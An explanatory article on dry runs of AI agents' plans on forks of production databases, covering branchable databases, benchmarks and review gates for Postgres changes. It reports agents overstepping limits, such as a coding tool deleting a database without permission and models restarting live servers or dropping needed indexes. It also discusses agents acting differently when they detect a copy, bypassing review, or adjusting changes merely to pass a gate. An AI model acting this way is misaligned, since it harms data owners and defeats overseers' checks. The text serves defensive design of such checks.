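# Dry runs of an AI agent's plan on a fork of production state

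## What a dry run on a fork is

A dry run on a fork is a rehearsal of a change to a live computer system. The system's production state is the data, settings and running processes that real users depend on now. A fork, which many database companies call a branch or clone, is an isolated, writable copy of that state taken at one moment. In the dry run, the whole plan is executed on the fork, and people or programs inspect its effects before anything touches the original system.

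The practice is now also used with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as database commands, file edits and calls to web services. An agent that only answers questions can be wrong without doing much harm. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a tax agent that estimates last quarter's revenue with one that also corrects the accounts and files the return. Every write the second agent makes to the data also has legal consequences. A bad write can sometimes be undone. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) recounts how a coding tool from the software company Replit deleted a database without permission in July 2025, and how stored checkpoints brought it back. A dry run is meant to catch such mistakes before they damage production data.

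*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Neon, which sells a version of the Postgres database that can be forked into branches, agents created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than humans. Much of that is probably exploration, in which an agent tries several ideas and keeps one. A dry run uses the same features for a narrower purpose, to decide whether one plan may reach production.

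### The loop

A dry run starts with making a fork, which the agent then works on instead of production. Most current systems make the fork by copy-on-write, which shares the original's data and copies only the parts that later change, so forking a large database can take less time and storage than copying it in full. *Best practices for AI agents*, documentation from the database vendor Tiger Data, recommends having the agent work on a fork and giving it read-only access to production, so that it cannot write to production if it confuses the two.

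The agent carries out its whole plan on the fork, because later steps act on the state that earlier steps leave. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to add loyalty tiers to a table of customers. The agent forks the database and adds an empty column, then forks again and fills the column from payment histories. Test queries show that poor thresholds have put almost all customers in the lowest tier. The agent returns to the branch with the empty column and fills it using new thresholds, and the tests pass. The first set of commands was valid, and the fault would have been hard to spot by reading them, because it depended on how the thresholds divided the real payment data.

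The before-and-after comparison can be a list of changed rows, a run of the application's own tests, a query that checks a rule the data must always satisfy, or a measurement of speed. A gate, which is a rule or a reviewer, then lets the plan reach production only if its dry run passes.

PostgresAI, which sells cloning software for Postgres, describes one such arrangement in *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026). AAA stands for Analyst, Auditor and Actor. The Analyst is a language model without write access to production. It investigates, drafts a change request and has it rehearsed on a clone. The Auditor, an independent model, reads the request and the measurements from the clone, then approves the request, rejects it or sends it back. The Actor is a deterministic program that applies only the approved steps. Only the Actor can write to production, because the Analyst could otherwise bypass the review.

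### A worked example

For example, a retailer might use an agent to reorder stock. All numbers in this example are invented. The inventory database lists 5,000 items, each with a reorder point, the stock level below which a nightly job writes a purchase order. The agent proposes to stop setting reorder points by hand and to compute them, along with order quantities, from recent sales and the suppliers' usual delivery time of three days.

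At 2 a.m. the operator makes two forks. The nightly job runs on the first with the old settings. On the second, the agent installs its rule before the same job runs. The first fork is the baseline, which the operator needs to separate the orders the rule caused from those that would have gone out that night anyway.

| Invented figures | Old settings | New rule | New rule, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
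| Items whose reorder point changed | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Purchase orders written | 200 | 260 | 260 |
| Orders for goods sold in cases of 12 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Total value of the orders | $61,000 | $424,000 | $72,000 |

A new rule could plausibly add 60 orders, but not raise the total to seven times the usual one. The operator sorts the new rows by value and finds 40 orders at the top, all for goods that come in cases of 12. The quantity column counts cases for those goods, but the rule wrote single units, so an order meant for 240 bottles went in as 240 cases. The 40 orders should have cost $32,000 but came to $384,000, twelve times as much, while the other 220 cost $40,000. The database accepted every row. The agent fixes the conversion, the operator takes a fresh fork, and the last column of the table shows the result.

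The dry run can't show how the suppliers will respond. On the fork, a stub, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer, replaces their ordering services and accepts every order. Suppose one real supplier used to receive 20 large orders a week from this retailer and now receives 90 small ones. It moves them to the back of its queue, and deliveries take nine days. The rule was written for three-day deliveries, so shelves run empty in the second week even though every number in the dry run looked right.

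The operator could try to simulate the suppliers too. *BranchBench*, by Ang and colleagues, describes an agent that forks 1,000 branches, simulates 30 days of possible order fulfilment in each and counts how often stock runs out. Such a simulation would help here only if someone had thought to include a supplier that slows down when its orders get smaller.

### Previews that describe effects without producing them

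Several weaker checks go by similar names. The file-copying program rsync has a dry-run flag that makes it list the files it would transfer. Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and networks, has a plan command that lists what it would create, change or delete. Such lists are easy to produce and often good enough, but the changes aren't actually made, so the next step can't be run on them. A preview of the retailer's plan might have correctly listed changes to 1,800 reorder points, but it would have missed the bad orders, which came one step later from a job that had to read the new values.

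A static check examines a command without running it. Althoubi (2026) built one for shell commands in *Look Before You Leap*. It covered 482 tools, caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. This is useful for a check that needs almost no resources. But it only checks whether a command is well formed, so a well-formed command that deletes the wrong customers would pass.

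Reading a command for its intent can also mislead. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that call tools, describes a call that filters candidates by some criterion. The call looks substantive and harmful, but it would do nothing if no candidate's record contained the field it names. To learn what such calls do, *Lumen-bench* ran the stored calls against a representative state and looked at what changed.

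The weakest preview is a language model's written guess. The programming tutorial *Dry-Run* has a model propose a command, predict its effects and rate how irreversible they are from 1 to 5. A fixed rule blocks anything rated 4 or higher, and a model acting as reviewer judges the rest. The rule blocked a command to delete users from a production table, but the model's forecast of "approximately 1000 rows" was not based on an actual table. The model also rated an email to 50 customers as easier to reverse than a line added to a personal notes file, and the reviewer blocked both. The tutorial lists actually running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment, as a possible extension.

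Three tasks with a model from 2024 are weak evidence. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on recorded agent runs, asking them whether an action would break a safety rule, either immediately or some steps later. Several models caught markedly fewer risky actions when they had to look past the next step. Their overall accuracy could still stay fairly steady, because most actions are harmless and a model is right about those when it raises no alarm.

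In these experiments, with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, checking each action by executing it worked no better than prediction. A gate driven by predictions raised a safety score, which measures how well an agent keeps to its permitted tools, data and information flows, from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the prediction with a real execution of each candidate action in a sandbox, the score was 84.7. Violations still turned up later in the run. The sandbox had verified one action at a time, but the harm could come from what the agent decided next, so approving each step was not the same as approving the whole plan. No condition had the agent rehearse its entire task before a reviewer judged the end state, so the experiment doesn't show how well a full dry run would work.

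### From the fork to production

After a dry run passes, production is unchanged. There are three ways to apply the rehearsed change to production, and they offer different guarantees.

Plan replay takes the exact steps run on the fork and executes them on production, as PostgresAI's Actor does, so the reviewer knows which commands production will receive. If production has changed in the meantime, their effect may still differ, depending largely on the form of the steps. The retailer's plan might consist of the rule and the job, which reads this morning's stock, or of the 260 finished orders, which reflect the stock at 2 a.m. Althoubi measured an extreme case with edits to program files. After a shift of a single line, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error, while edits that quote the text they replace failed cleanly.

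Replay can also check that the real system behaves as the copy did. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plays puzzle games by first writing a program that imitates the game. A plan executor runs a sequence of moves in the imitation and plays the same moves in the real game. It compares the two screens after each step and stops at the first difference. The same safeguard would suit a fork, though the copy here is a model of the game. However, the agent in that system could still bypass the executor and reach the game directly.

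In an agent re-run, the operator starts the agent again on production and lets it choose its steps again. The dry run gives the least assurance here, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different commands. It shows only that the agent managed the task once on a similar state. The operator gains flexibility, because the agent can take account of changes to the stock table since the night.

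A run can be part replay and part live. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system called ActiveGraph, which logs every event in an agent's run and can branch the run at any point. ActiveGraph takes everything before that point from the log, without calling the model again, and the agent makes live decisions after it. If someone changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps stay fixed.

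The remaining route is to publish the fork, which means replacing production with the copy or applying the copy's changes to production. If production has not changed since the fork, users get exactly the state that the reviewer inspected. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes an operating system design that enforces this condition by making the original read-only while it has branches. The first branch to succeed applies its changes in one indivisible step, and the system discards the others.

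A shop that sells all day cannot freeze its stock table, and replacing the table at 9 a.m. with a fork taken at 2 a.m. would erase seven hours of sales. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a database that runs inside a web browser, lets a long-lived branch move its starting point up to the latest state of the main line before merging. This gives the reviewer an untested combination, so the checks should run again. Publishing the data also doesn't send orders to a supplier, so somebody still has to release them.

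### Where rehearsal and reality part

Fidelity is how closely the dry run's outcome matches the real one on the measures used to approve or reject the plan. The retailer's fork was faithful for rows and order values but useless for delivery times. A false clearance is a plan that passes the dry run and then does harm in production. A false alarm is a plan that fails the dry run but would have been safe in production.

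PostgresAI ran recorded changes by AI models through its clone checks and Auditor. Together, these stopped 12 of the 13 changes that had done measured harm and approved 377 of the 378 others. They wrongly cleared one change and wrongly blocked at most one, since the 378 include changes that the company had not classified as safe. PostgresAI describes the test as retrospective and in-sample, so these figures probably overstate the method's accuracy.

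Safety and task-completion scores mean little separately. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately inverted the predictions that fed their gate, the task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7 while the safety score rose to 90.1, since an agent that gets almost nothing done also does little harm.

Most of the ways a fork misleads come from five kinds of mismatch. The first is incomplete state, where the fork leaves out something the plan depends on. *Agentic Data Environments*, by Ang and colleagues, gives the example of an agent working in a Python program with an open database connection. If the operator forks only the database, the Python program keeps using cached details of tables that have since changed. Forking only the Python program is worse, because all its experimental writes go to the one shared database.

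The second is a lack of load or a different machine layout. A fork usually has no customers using it. PostgresAI cites a function that creates a temporary table, which passes its test with no idle connections but runs into internal contention when there are thousands. Layout matters because an index, the structure that speeds up lookups, may appear unused on the main server while a replica, a second server that answers queries from a copy of the data, relies on it heavily. On a one-server fork, that index would look safe to delete.

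Third, the fork lacks outside services. An external effect is one that leaves the forked system, such as an email, a payment or a call to another company's service. IT Brew quotes an executive at Rubrik, which sells a rollback tool for agents, warning that bank transfers and actions outside an organisation are harder to undo. A dry run therefore has to block external effects, usually with stubs, so it can't show how the outside party would have reacted. If the operator forgets a stub, the retailer's dry run places 260 real orders.

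The fourth, state drift, is change in production between the fork and the real execution. It grows with every hour a reviewer takes, so careful review makes the dry run's evidence somewhat less current.

The fifth is an agent that behaves differently in the copy. This can happen by chance when the agent runs again. The agent may also notice signs that it is on a copy, such as a lack of traffic or a supplier that answers every order in the same words, and act with more or less care than it would on the real system. Plan replay removes most of the problem because the agent makes no new choices on production. It does not help if the plan's steps check where they are running.

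Dry runs on a fork can be compared with three older practices. A staging environment is a standing test system built to resemble production, usually with separate data. *Enabling evolutionary database development*, from Thoughtworks, reports that teams had to patch and synchronise each staging environment separately, so it drifted from the original. A canary release applies a change first to a small share of real traffic or machines, and engineers watch the result before extending it. With shadow traffic, a new version receives copies of real requests, and its answers are recorded but not sent to users.

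## Branchable databases: how forks are made and what they cost

A dry run needs at least one fork of the production database, and some ways of testing a plan need a thousand. How many forks an operator can practically run depends on how the database creates them. *BranchBench*, the Columbia University benchmark with the loyalty-tier example, measures the performance of six forking methods. Ang and colleagues released it in April 2026. Three of the methods come from Neon, Xata and Tiger Data, which sell hosted Postgres with forks. The fourth is Dolt, a database with version control like that of Git, the tool programmers use to track changes to code. The other two use features of plain Postgres.

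### Transactions and full copies

Databases have long let programs try a change and undo it. A transaction groups several commands so that the program can commit them all or roll them all back. A savepoint marks a place inside a transaction that the program can return to. An agent could run a whole plan in a transaction on the production database, look at the result and roll everything back.

A transaction can work for a short plan, but it lasts only as long as its connection, so a reviewer can't come back to it the next day. While it stays open, the database must keep old row versions that it would otherwise remove, and customers must wait to update any row the plan has changed. The agent also can't keep two attempts side by side, because returning to a savepoint discards everything done since. To compare two candidate indexes, for example, it must build them one after the other.

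A full copy has none of these problems but takes time and space. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied a 100 GB test table in 115 seconds, using 34 GB of extra storage. A fork of the same table took 0.2 seconds and 314 KB. Postgres 18 can also clone a database quickly by sharing its disk blocks, if the server has a suitable file system, but it must first disconnect everyone from the original. A shop can't do that to its stock database during business hours.

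### Forking without copying

The fast methods all use copy-on-write. They differ in which layer of the system tracks changes, and that layer largely determines which operations become slow.

Xata and Tiger Data fork databases at the disk level. Their storage systems divide the disk into blocks and keep an index of where each block is. To make a fork, the system creates a second index that points to the same blocks. When the agent changes a row on the fork, the system writes a new version of the block that contains the row and points the fork's index to it, while production's index still points to the old one. The system handles changes to production the same way, so changes made there after the fork was created don't affect the fork. In the retailer's dry run, the fork would need new blocks for the 1,800 changed reorder points and the new purchase orders, but it would still share years of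 sales history with production.

Postgres needs no changes for this, because the storage behaves like an ordinary disk. But the vendor has to start a new Postgres server for each fork before the agent can connect, and changing even a few bytes copies a whole block.

Neon uses the write-ahead log, where Postgres records every change before applying it to the data files so that it can recover after a crash. Neon sends this log to separate storage servers, which can rebuild any page (a small, fixed-size piece of a table) as it stood at an earlier moment by replaying the log up to that point. To make a fork, Neon marks a position in the log. The fork shares everything before the mark and writes its own log from there on. Reading a page that isn't in memory can be slow, since the storage servers may have to replay a chain of log entries first. Neon also has to keep the old log for as long as any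 fork depends on it, so forgotten forks keep taking up storage.

Dolt stores its tables as a tree, with the rows in the leaves. It identifies each part of the tree by a hash, a short value computed from the contents. Each parent lists the hashes of its children, so the root's hash identifies the entire database. A fork is a new name for an existing root. When the agent changes a row, Dolt writes a new leaf and new parents all the way up to a new root, and reuses the rest of the tree. The drawback is that Dolt has to work down the tree for every read.

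After the agent's plan has run on the fork, the fingerprints make it faster to find what changed. If two parts of the tree have the same fingerprint, their contents are the same, so Dolt can skip them when it lists the rows that differ between the fork and the original. A storage layer that tracks blocks or log positions doesn't track rows, and Gou and colleagues note that Neon can't report row-level differences between two forks. An operator can write a query that compares the tables, but in Gou and colleagues' tests, such a query took more than five minutes to find 1,000 changed rows in the 100 GB table. The built-in comparison in their own database took 0.2 seconds.

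### Five workloads

In *BranchBench*, workers that stand in for agents repeatedly fork an existing state, change the fork, run queries to judge the result and then delete the fork with a set probability. Workers can also fork the surviving states, so the forks form a growing tree. The commands come from fixed templates for a database of orders, stock and customers.

In the software development workload, workers add columns, fill them and test the result, as in the loyalty-tier example. In failure reproduction, the agent looks for the transaction that corrupted some data. It forks a known good state, replays the first half of a log of 1,000 transactions and checks whether the error has appeared. It halves the remaining range and tries again, so about ten forks are enough. Data cleaning involves trying different repairs side by side, such as deleting customers without a recorded balance or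 filling the gaps with an estimate.

The tree search workload imitates Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a plan one decision at a time. In Ang and colleagues' example, an agent must choose a warehouse for each pending order. It forks the database, assigns one order to a warehouse and reduces that warehouse's stock. It then assigns the remaining orders by a quick rule and adds up the shipping costs. If the total is low, the agent explores further choices from that fork; otherwise it tries other forks. The last workload, simulation, starts many random futures from a single state.

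The table shows what each workload specified and how many of its steps Neon and Dolt completed. Each step makes one fork. The depth is the longest permitted chain of forks made from other forks.

| Workload | Forks requested | Depth | Chance of deletion after the test | Neon completed | Dolt completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 3 | 10% | 25 | all |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | 1 | 100% | all | all |
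| Data cleaning | 200 | 3 | 0% | 26 | all |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 25 | 10% | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 348 | unknown |

### A thousand forks for one strategy

A single dry run gives one outcome, which is usually enough for a change like the loyalty tiers, because the same commands on the same data should give the same rows. The result of a strategy, such as a reorder rule, also depends on what customers buy over the following weeks, which nobody knows when the fork is made.

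Ang and colleagues describe a 1,000-fork simulation for this purpose, in which each fork gets 30 days of different random orders. Each simulated day adds orders, reduces stock and triggers replenishment for any item below its threshold. A final query combines the number of stockouts and total cost from each fork into a distribution, which shows how often stock ran out and how widely the costs varied. The agent then deletes the forks.

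The number of forks matters most for rare outcomes. Suppose a reorder rule empties the shelves in 2% of months. The chance that *n* independent simulations all miss this is 0.98ⁿ, which is 98% for one fork, 67% for 20 and just under 5% for 150. With 1,000 forks, the agent would see about 20 bad months and could estimate the risk at roughly 1 to 3%. To compare two rules, it could use 2,000 forks to run both against the same 1,000 sequences of orders, so that neither is tested on easier months. The comparison could also show that the rule with the lower average cost has the worse bad months.

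The forks supply the real starting stock and the real tables, but somebody still has to decide how much demand varies and whether many products can sell out together. If the simulated demand is too steady, 1,000 forks will give a precise but wrong answer. The simulation workload in *BranchBench* makes 50 changes on each fork, runs one query and deletes the fork. It measures whether a database can keep up with this workload, and doesn't compare the simulated months with real ones.

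### Why no system finished

None of the six methods completed all five workloads within the two-hour limit per workload. Plain Postgres transactions and Postgres 18 clones finished failure reproduction and simulation. These two workloads delete every fork right after its test, so they never need to return to one. The other three need several forks to stay available while work continues elsewhere in the tree.

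Xata and Tiger Data took far longer than the others to create forks. Tiger Data completed only the failure reproduction part of the benchmark and ran into undocumented rate limits. Xata's team switched off access during the experiments for DAPLab, the Columbia group behind the benchmark. DAPLab says neither service ran reliably enough to support meaningful conclusions. The results are therefore little evidence for or against disk-level forking.

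Neon took up to 25 times as long as Dolt to create a fork and up to 1,500 times as long to switch to another. Neon attaches a separate compute instance, in effect a small database server, to every fork, and each request to create or connect to a fork must cross a network to Neon's control system. Dolt only has to update a few local records. In the tree search, though, a limit of 20 forks active at once stopped Neon. It completed its first steps quickly and then stalled at 33. It probably got further in the simulation because finished trials deleted their forks and made room for others.

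Once a fork was running on Neon, queries were fast, and additional forks didn't compete for the same processor. Dolt could keep creating forks, but Ang and colleagues report that reads covering many rows or joining tables took 5 to 4,000 times as long as on Neon. Dolt was faster than Neon at looking up a single row, because its data were on the same machine.

Ang and colleagues attribute Dolt's slow reads to its tree, which grows as forks and changes accumulate. All of Dolt's forks also run in one process on one machine, so total queries per second stopped rising at four forks in a test of range reads. Dolt had completed 170 steps of the tree search by the two-hour limit. In the simulation it became so slow that it failed to shut down properly, and the researchers couldn't recover a count.

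Forks can share little storage when a workload rewrites much of a table. The software development workload does this by adding a column and filling it for every customer. Neon used 4.0 GB of extra space on it and Dolt 93 MB, even though Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps. Dolt used more space than Neon in data cleaning, where each fork adds a column with the same default value in every row. Postgres, and therefore Neon, records that default once, but Dolt writes it into each row. Neon's usage figures update only once an hour and may miss forks that no longer exist, so only the rough sizes are reliable.

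### How far the results carry over

*BranchBench* runs a single task with the database to itself. No customers place orders while the workers fork it, so the tests don't measure how much forking would slow a live shop. The database is also small, with only 150,000 orders across the five warehouses used in the full test.

Neon and Dolt weren't tested under the same conditions either. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Ang and colleagues explain that they used Neon's hosted service because they couldn't get its open-source edition to run reliably, but ran Dolt on a rented server. Part of Neon's delay in creating forks is therefore network time. The network can't explain Dolt's slow queries, since it put Neon at a disadvantage there.

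The tests date from March 2026, and Dolt has changed since. DoltHub (2026), which makes Dolt, accepted the results in June and wrote that there was "no good excuse" for a query that took 4,000 times as long as on Neon. But it objected that the benchmark queries each fork over a separate connection and combines the answers outside the database, although Dolt can query several forks in one command.

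Three weeks later, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) traced two of the slow queries to faults in Doltgres, the Postgres-compatible edition that Ang and colleagues had tested. One query fetches about 100 neighbouring orders. It took about 1,032 milliseconds because Doltgres read all 150,000 rows instead of using the table's index. After a fix it took 1.6 milliseconds, almost the same as in plain Postgres. The other query totals stockouts and costs at the end of a simulation. It took 44 seconds because Doltgres joined two tables inefficiently, and DoltHub cut this to 4 seconds. Postgres takes 0.2 seconds, partly because it can spread the work over several processor cores.

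These are the vendor's own measurements of single queries, published without new runs of the full workloads. Still, they suggest that much of the factor of 4,000 came from an immature query planner, the part of a database that decides how to carry out a query, and not from the way Dolt makes forks. One of Ang and colleagues' tests supports this, because adding more forks to the database didn't slow down a single worker reading from a single fork. DoltHub's *One Week Out* (2026) announced version 1.0 of Doltgres for 6 August, so a test today would use noticeably different software.

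Neon's limit is a policy that predates the benchmark. Neon (2023) introduced a safety limit of 20 active compute instances, beyond which it would create a new instance but not activate it. Neon (2024) described this limit as a default that protects accounts from unintended usage. The workshop paper reports that the limit applied even on Neon's most expensive plan, although the company's documentation calls it a soft limit. Neon doesn't appear to have responded to the benchmark publicly or removed the default. A higher limit would let the tree search go further, but each active fork would still need its own paid compute instance.

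Two research systems from September 2026 overcome the obstacles in different ways. Gou and colleagues, most of whom work for the database company MatrixOrigin, built forking into its product MatrixOne. They report up to 1,000 agents making forks at the same time. A software development workload took 139 seconds on MatrixOne and 1,939 seconds on Dolt.

*Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) adds forks to existing databases without changing the database software. It gives each fork a range of numbers and stores each version of a row with the range in which that version is valid. If a row is valid from 1 to 100, production reading at position 40 and a new fork reading at position 2 both get that row. When the fork changes the row, Chronos stores the new value for positions 2 to 39 and keeps the old value for the others, so production still reads the old row. A query can find the right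 version with a range check, however deep the tree of forks is. Ang and colleagues had mentioned the possibility of forking through stored row versions but knew of nobody who had built it. *Zeta-Lite*, the database that runs in a browser, also forks this way, using timestamps.

Zhou and colleagues report that Chronos completes all five *BranchBench* workloads and runs the tree search six times as fast as Doltgres. In their other tests, databases with Chronos were 1.12 to 1.75 times slower than the same databases without versioning. Every query to the tables, including those from production, has to go through Chronos, so a company couldn't attach it just for a dry run. Its customers would probably notice some of the slowdown even when no agent was running.

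### One fork, a few or thousands

Liu and colleagues observed that agents at Neon made 20 times as many branches and 50 times as many rollbacks as people. If both figures cover the same users, the agents rolled back 2.5 times as often per branch. These ratios don't measure how many forks an agent keeps active at once, which is where Neon hit its limit in the benchmark. DAPLab itself says that production workloads don't yet put full strain on these databases.

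Forking is now fast enough to create one fork per plan. *Agentic Data Environments* reports that many of the systems needed seconds or minutes to create a fork. That delay would slow a tree search severely, because the search has to wait at every step, but it hardly matters for a dry run that a person will spend half an hour reviewing. Running the plan is likely to take longer than creating the fork. An operator should also check where the fork runs. A heavy test on Neon uses the fork's own compute instance, while on Dolt it competes for resources with everything else on the same server, possibly including production.

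It is also practical to make a few forks, for a baseline and two or three versions of a plan. Neon allows up to 20 at once by default. Dolt handled 200 forks in the data cleaning workload with none deleted, so somewhat larger comparisons are possible if their queries are light.

Thousands of forks are realistic if each one is short-lived. A simulation can make a fork, run one random month, save the two totals and delete the fork before starting the next, so it needs only a few forks at a time. It can also run without a branchable database. Plain Postgres transactions completed the simulation workload on a database with no other users, and an operator could recreate those conditions by making one ordinary fork of production and running the 1,000 trials inside it. A tree search over hundreds of live, nested forks still requires a research system such as Chronos.

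## Rehearsing changes to a live Postgres database

Ang and colleagues ran their forking tests on databases without customers. The lack of customers matters little if the operator only wants to know which rows a plan will change, but it can hide locking problems. A command can be valid and produce exactly the right rows, yet stop every customer from placing an order for ten minutes because it needs a lock that another query holds. A dry run that only compares the data before and after the command would not detect this.

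The main evidence on whether dry runs catch this kind of harm comes from PGAIBench v0.2, a benchmark that PostgresAI published in November 2026. PostgresAI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells DBLab, which makes copy-on-write forks of Postgres databases, and advertises it as a way to test every change on a full copy first. No outside group appears to have repeated the tests or commented on the results.

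### Models acting alone

Each test cluster in PGAIBench has two servers running Postgres 18.7. The primary accepts all writes and sends its write-ahead log to the standby, which replays the log to keep its copy of the data up to date. A standby can take over if the primary fails, and many companies also use it as a read replica. While a model works on its task, other programs keep using the database, so a bad change can delay or break their work.

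In the first arrangement, where the models acted alone, PostgresAI measured 13 harms to the live clusters. Knowing more about Postgres didn't reliably prevent them. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, tied for the highest score, but in all five attempts at one task it violated an implied requirement not to restart the server. Three of those attempts broke a live primary. The other two stopped in rehearsal, but only because the results crossed a threshold the model had set for itself.

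A dry run can easily miss a restart that the task only implicitly forbids, because restarting a fork may take a few seconds and doesn't disconnect any customers. To catch the restart, the operator has to make the limit explicit, either by connecting test clients to the fork and counting their dropped connections or by writing a rule that forbids restarts.

### The gate and the reviewer

The second arrangement is the Analyst, Auditor and Actor design described earlier, in which one model proposes a change and another reviews it. The Actor rehearses every step on a clone with its own primary and standby, which automatically stops changes that break queries, stall on locks or hang replication. The rehearsal uses no language model, so it adds no model costs.

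PostgresAI took the changes that models had made in the first arrangement and replayed them through this process.

| Changes replayed | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had done measured harm | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Safe or unclassified | 1 | 377 | 378 |

So few of these changes did harm that a gate that approved everything would have made the right decision on about 97% of them. The two rows are therefore separate, because a combined figure would hide how well the process catches harmful changes. The first row is less certain because it contains only 13 cases. If the harms were independent, a rough 95% interval for the share of harmful changes that the process blocks would run from 67% to 99%. At 67%, one harmful change in three would get through.

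The harms probably weren't independent. Claude Fable 5.2 broke a live primary three times on the same task, and a gate that detects the fault once will probably detect it every time. If those three are among the 13 and the gate caught them all, counting them as one case leaves 10 of 11 caught, and the interval widens slightly to 62–98%. The estimate in the second row is firmer, since one blocked change in 378 gives an interval of about 0.05% to 1.5%. However, some of the unclassified changes may have been harmful in ways nobody measured.

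PostgresAI calls the test "retrospective and in-sample", which are two separate weaknesses. The test is retrospective because the models had already made the changes, without expecting a review. A model that knows about the gate might behave differently. It might use the clone to find and fix its own mistakes, but it might also take less care, or adjust a change until it passes without making it safer.

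A retrospective test also can't show whether the work gets done. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving eight automated systems a separate set of 106 faults to repair in running Postgres databases, restoring a snapshot before each run to keep the conditions repeatable. The systems achieved the required outcome in 19.6% of runs, but only 12.4% of runs also passed the safety checks. The best system reached 17.9%, while a human database administrator reached 93.4%.

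*DBA-Bench* used its snapshots to repeat tests, and its published results don't involve a rehearsal before each repair. A rehearsal that caught every unsafe repair could have blocked them, but without a second attempt, the share of safe repairs would have stayed at 12.4%. PostgresAI's Auditor can send a proposal back to the Analyst for another attempt, but replaying old changes can't show how often the next proposal would be better.

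In-sample means that the process was scored on cases its designers had used to develop it. A designer who has seen a model drop an index that a replica needs can add a check for that fault, and the gate will then catch that case. Catching it doesn't show how the gate would handle an unfamiliar fault. *DiagDBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose and repair databases, separates 6,940 training cases from 454 expert-annotated test cases. It also recreates faults from companies' diagnosis records. A similar set of unseen faults would test a gate more fairly.

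Another reason to expect worse results outside the benchmark is that the live clusters and the clone each had two servers. A real company may have more servers, years of data and jobs that run only at the end of the month. The gate's accuracy will depend on how many of the conditions that make a change dangerous also exist on the clone.

### A lock behind a slow query

Postgres uses locks to stop commands from interfering with one another. Customers can normally read a table and update different rows at the same time because the locks they need are compatible. Many commands that change a table's structure need an access exclusive lock, which conflicts with every other lock on the table, so they have to wait until all current users of the table have finished.

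Suppose the retailer's agent is adding a rule that makes the database reject orders with a negative quantity. At 9:00 a finance report starts a 12-minute read of the orders table. At 9:02 the agent's command needs a lock on the table and has to wait for the report. A customer's query arrives one second later. It could have run alongside the report, but Postgres queues it behind the agent's command, because otherwise a steady stream of readers could keep that command waiting forever. The command can't start until the report finishes at 9:12, and by then some customers have waited almost ten minutes.

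Customers may also have to wait while the command runs. Plain `ADD CHECK` holds the lock while it reads the whole table to make sure that existing rows obey the new rule. The option `NOT VALID` leaves this check to a separate command that lets customers keep using the table. But PostgresAI points out that `NOT VALID` doesn't prevent the queue, since adding the rule still requires the lock for a moment.

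On a quiet fork, the agent's command gets its lock immediately. To reveal the queue, the operator has to have a slow query running on the same table when the step begins, along with many short queries whose delays the gate can measure. Copying the average load may miss the slow query if it comes from a finance report that runs only once a day. To create the bad case, the operator can open a transaction on the fork, read the table, and leave the transaction open.

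Almost any structural change will get stuck behind such a transaction, so the rehearsal is useful for showing how the plan handles the wait. PostgresAI recommends a lock timeout with retries. With a two-second timeout, a command that can't get the lock in that time gives up, lets customers' waiting queries run, and is retried later. The timeout limits only the wait for the lock, not how long the command holds it, so the plan should combine it with `NOT VALID`.

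The dry run should also include failed attempts. For example, `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY` builds an index while customers keep writing to the table. If it fails, Postgres leaves an invalid index behind, and PostgresAI warns that engineers often wrongly assume such indexes are harmless. If the plan has only been rehearsed successfully, it may have no step for removing the invalid index.

A fork also can't show what will be using the table the next morning. Autovacuum, a background process that clears away old row versions, usually stops if another command needs to lock the table. But Postgres numbers its transactions from a limited range, and autovacuum won't stop while it is preventing those numbers from running out. The operator needs to check production for such a run, and for slow queries, just before the replay, which takes seconds.

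### What happens on the standby

A change that looks harmless on the primary can still cause problems on a standby, such as dropping an index that only the standby's queries use. Removing an unused index saves work, because every write to a table has to update its indexes. But each Postgres server counts only its own queries' use of an index, so the primary's count can be zero even if the standby uses the index.

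In PGAIBench, Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, dropped indexes that looked unused on the primary, and the replica became severely slow. Checks that covered only the primary missed the problem, even though the clone had a standby. The operator therefore has to run the replica's usual queries on the cloned standby, and the gate has to measure how long they take.

The dry run would still miss a report that runs once a quarter unless somebody included it. An easier safeguard is to read the counters on every production server over a long period. The fork's counters can mislead, because Postgres resets them when a server starts from a copy of a running server's files. An agent that looks for unused indexes on a fresh fork might find that every index appears unused. PostgresAI treats an index without recorded scans as a finding to investigate, and advises users to check the statistics history, the workload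 and any constraints before removing it. An index that prevents duplicate customer numbers can be essential even if no query ever reads it.

Changing some settings can stop replication. One of them, `max_locks_per_transaction`, helps determine how much memory Postgres sets aside for locks. The standby needs a value at least as high as the primary's. If an agent raises it on the primary first, the standby stops replaying the log until someone restarts it with a high enough value. The primary keeps taking orders, while queries on the standby return increasingly outdated data. If the primary then fails, the standby has to catch up before it can take over.

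A fork with only one server would accept the new value and show no problem. The clone needs a standby that starts with production's settings, and the gate has to measure how far the standby falls behind after the change. It should keep measuring for a while, since a two-second delay may be normal but a delay that grows by one second every second means replay has stopped. The rehearsal would also show that the plan works if the agent changes the standby first.

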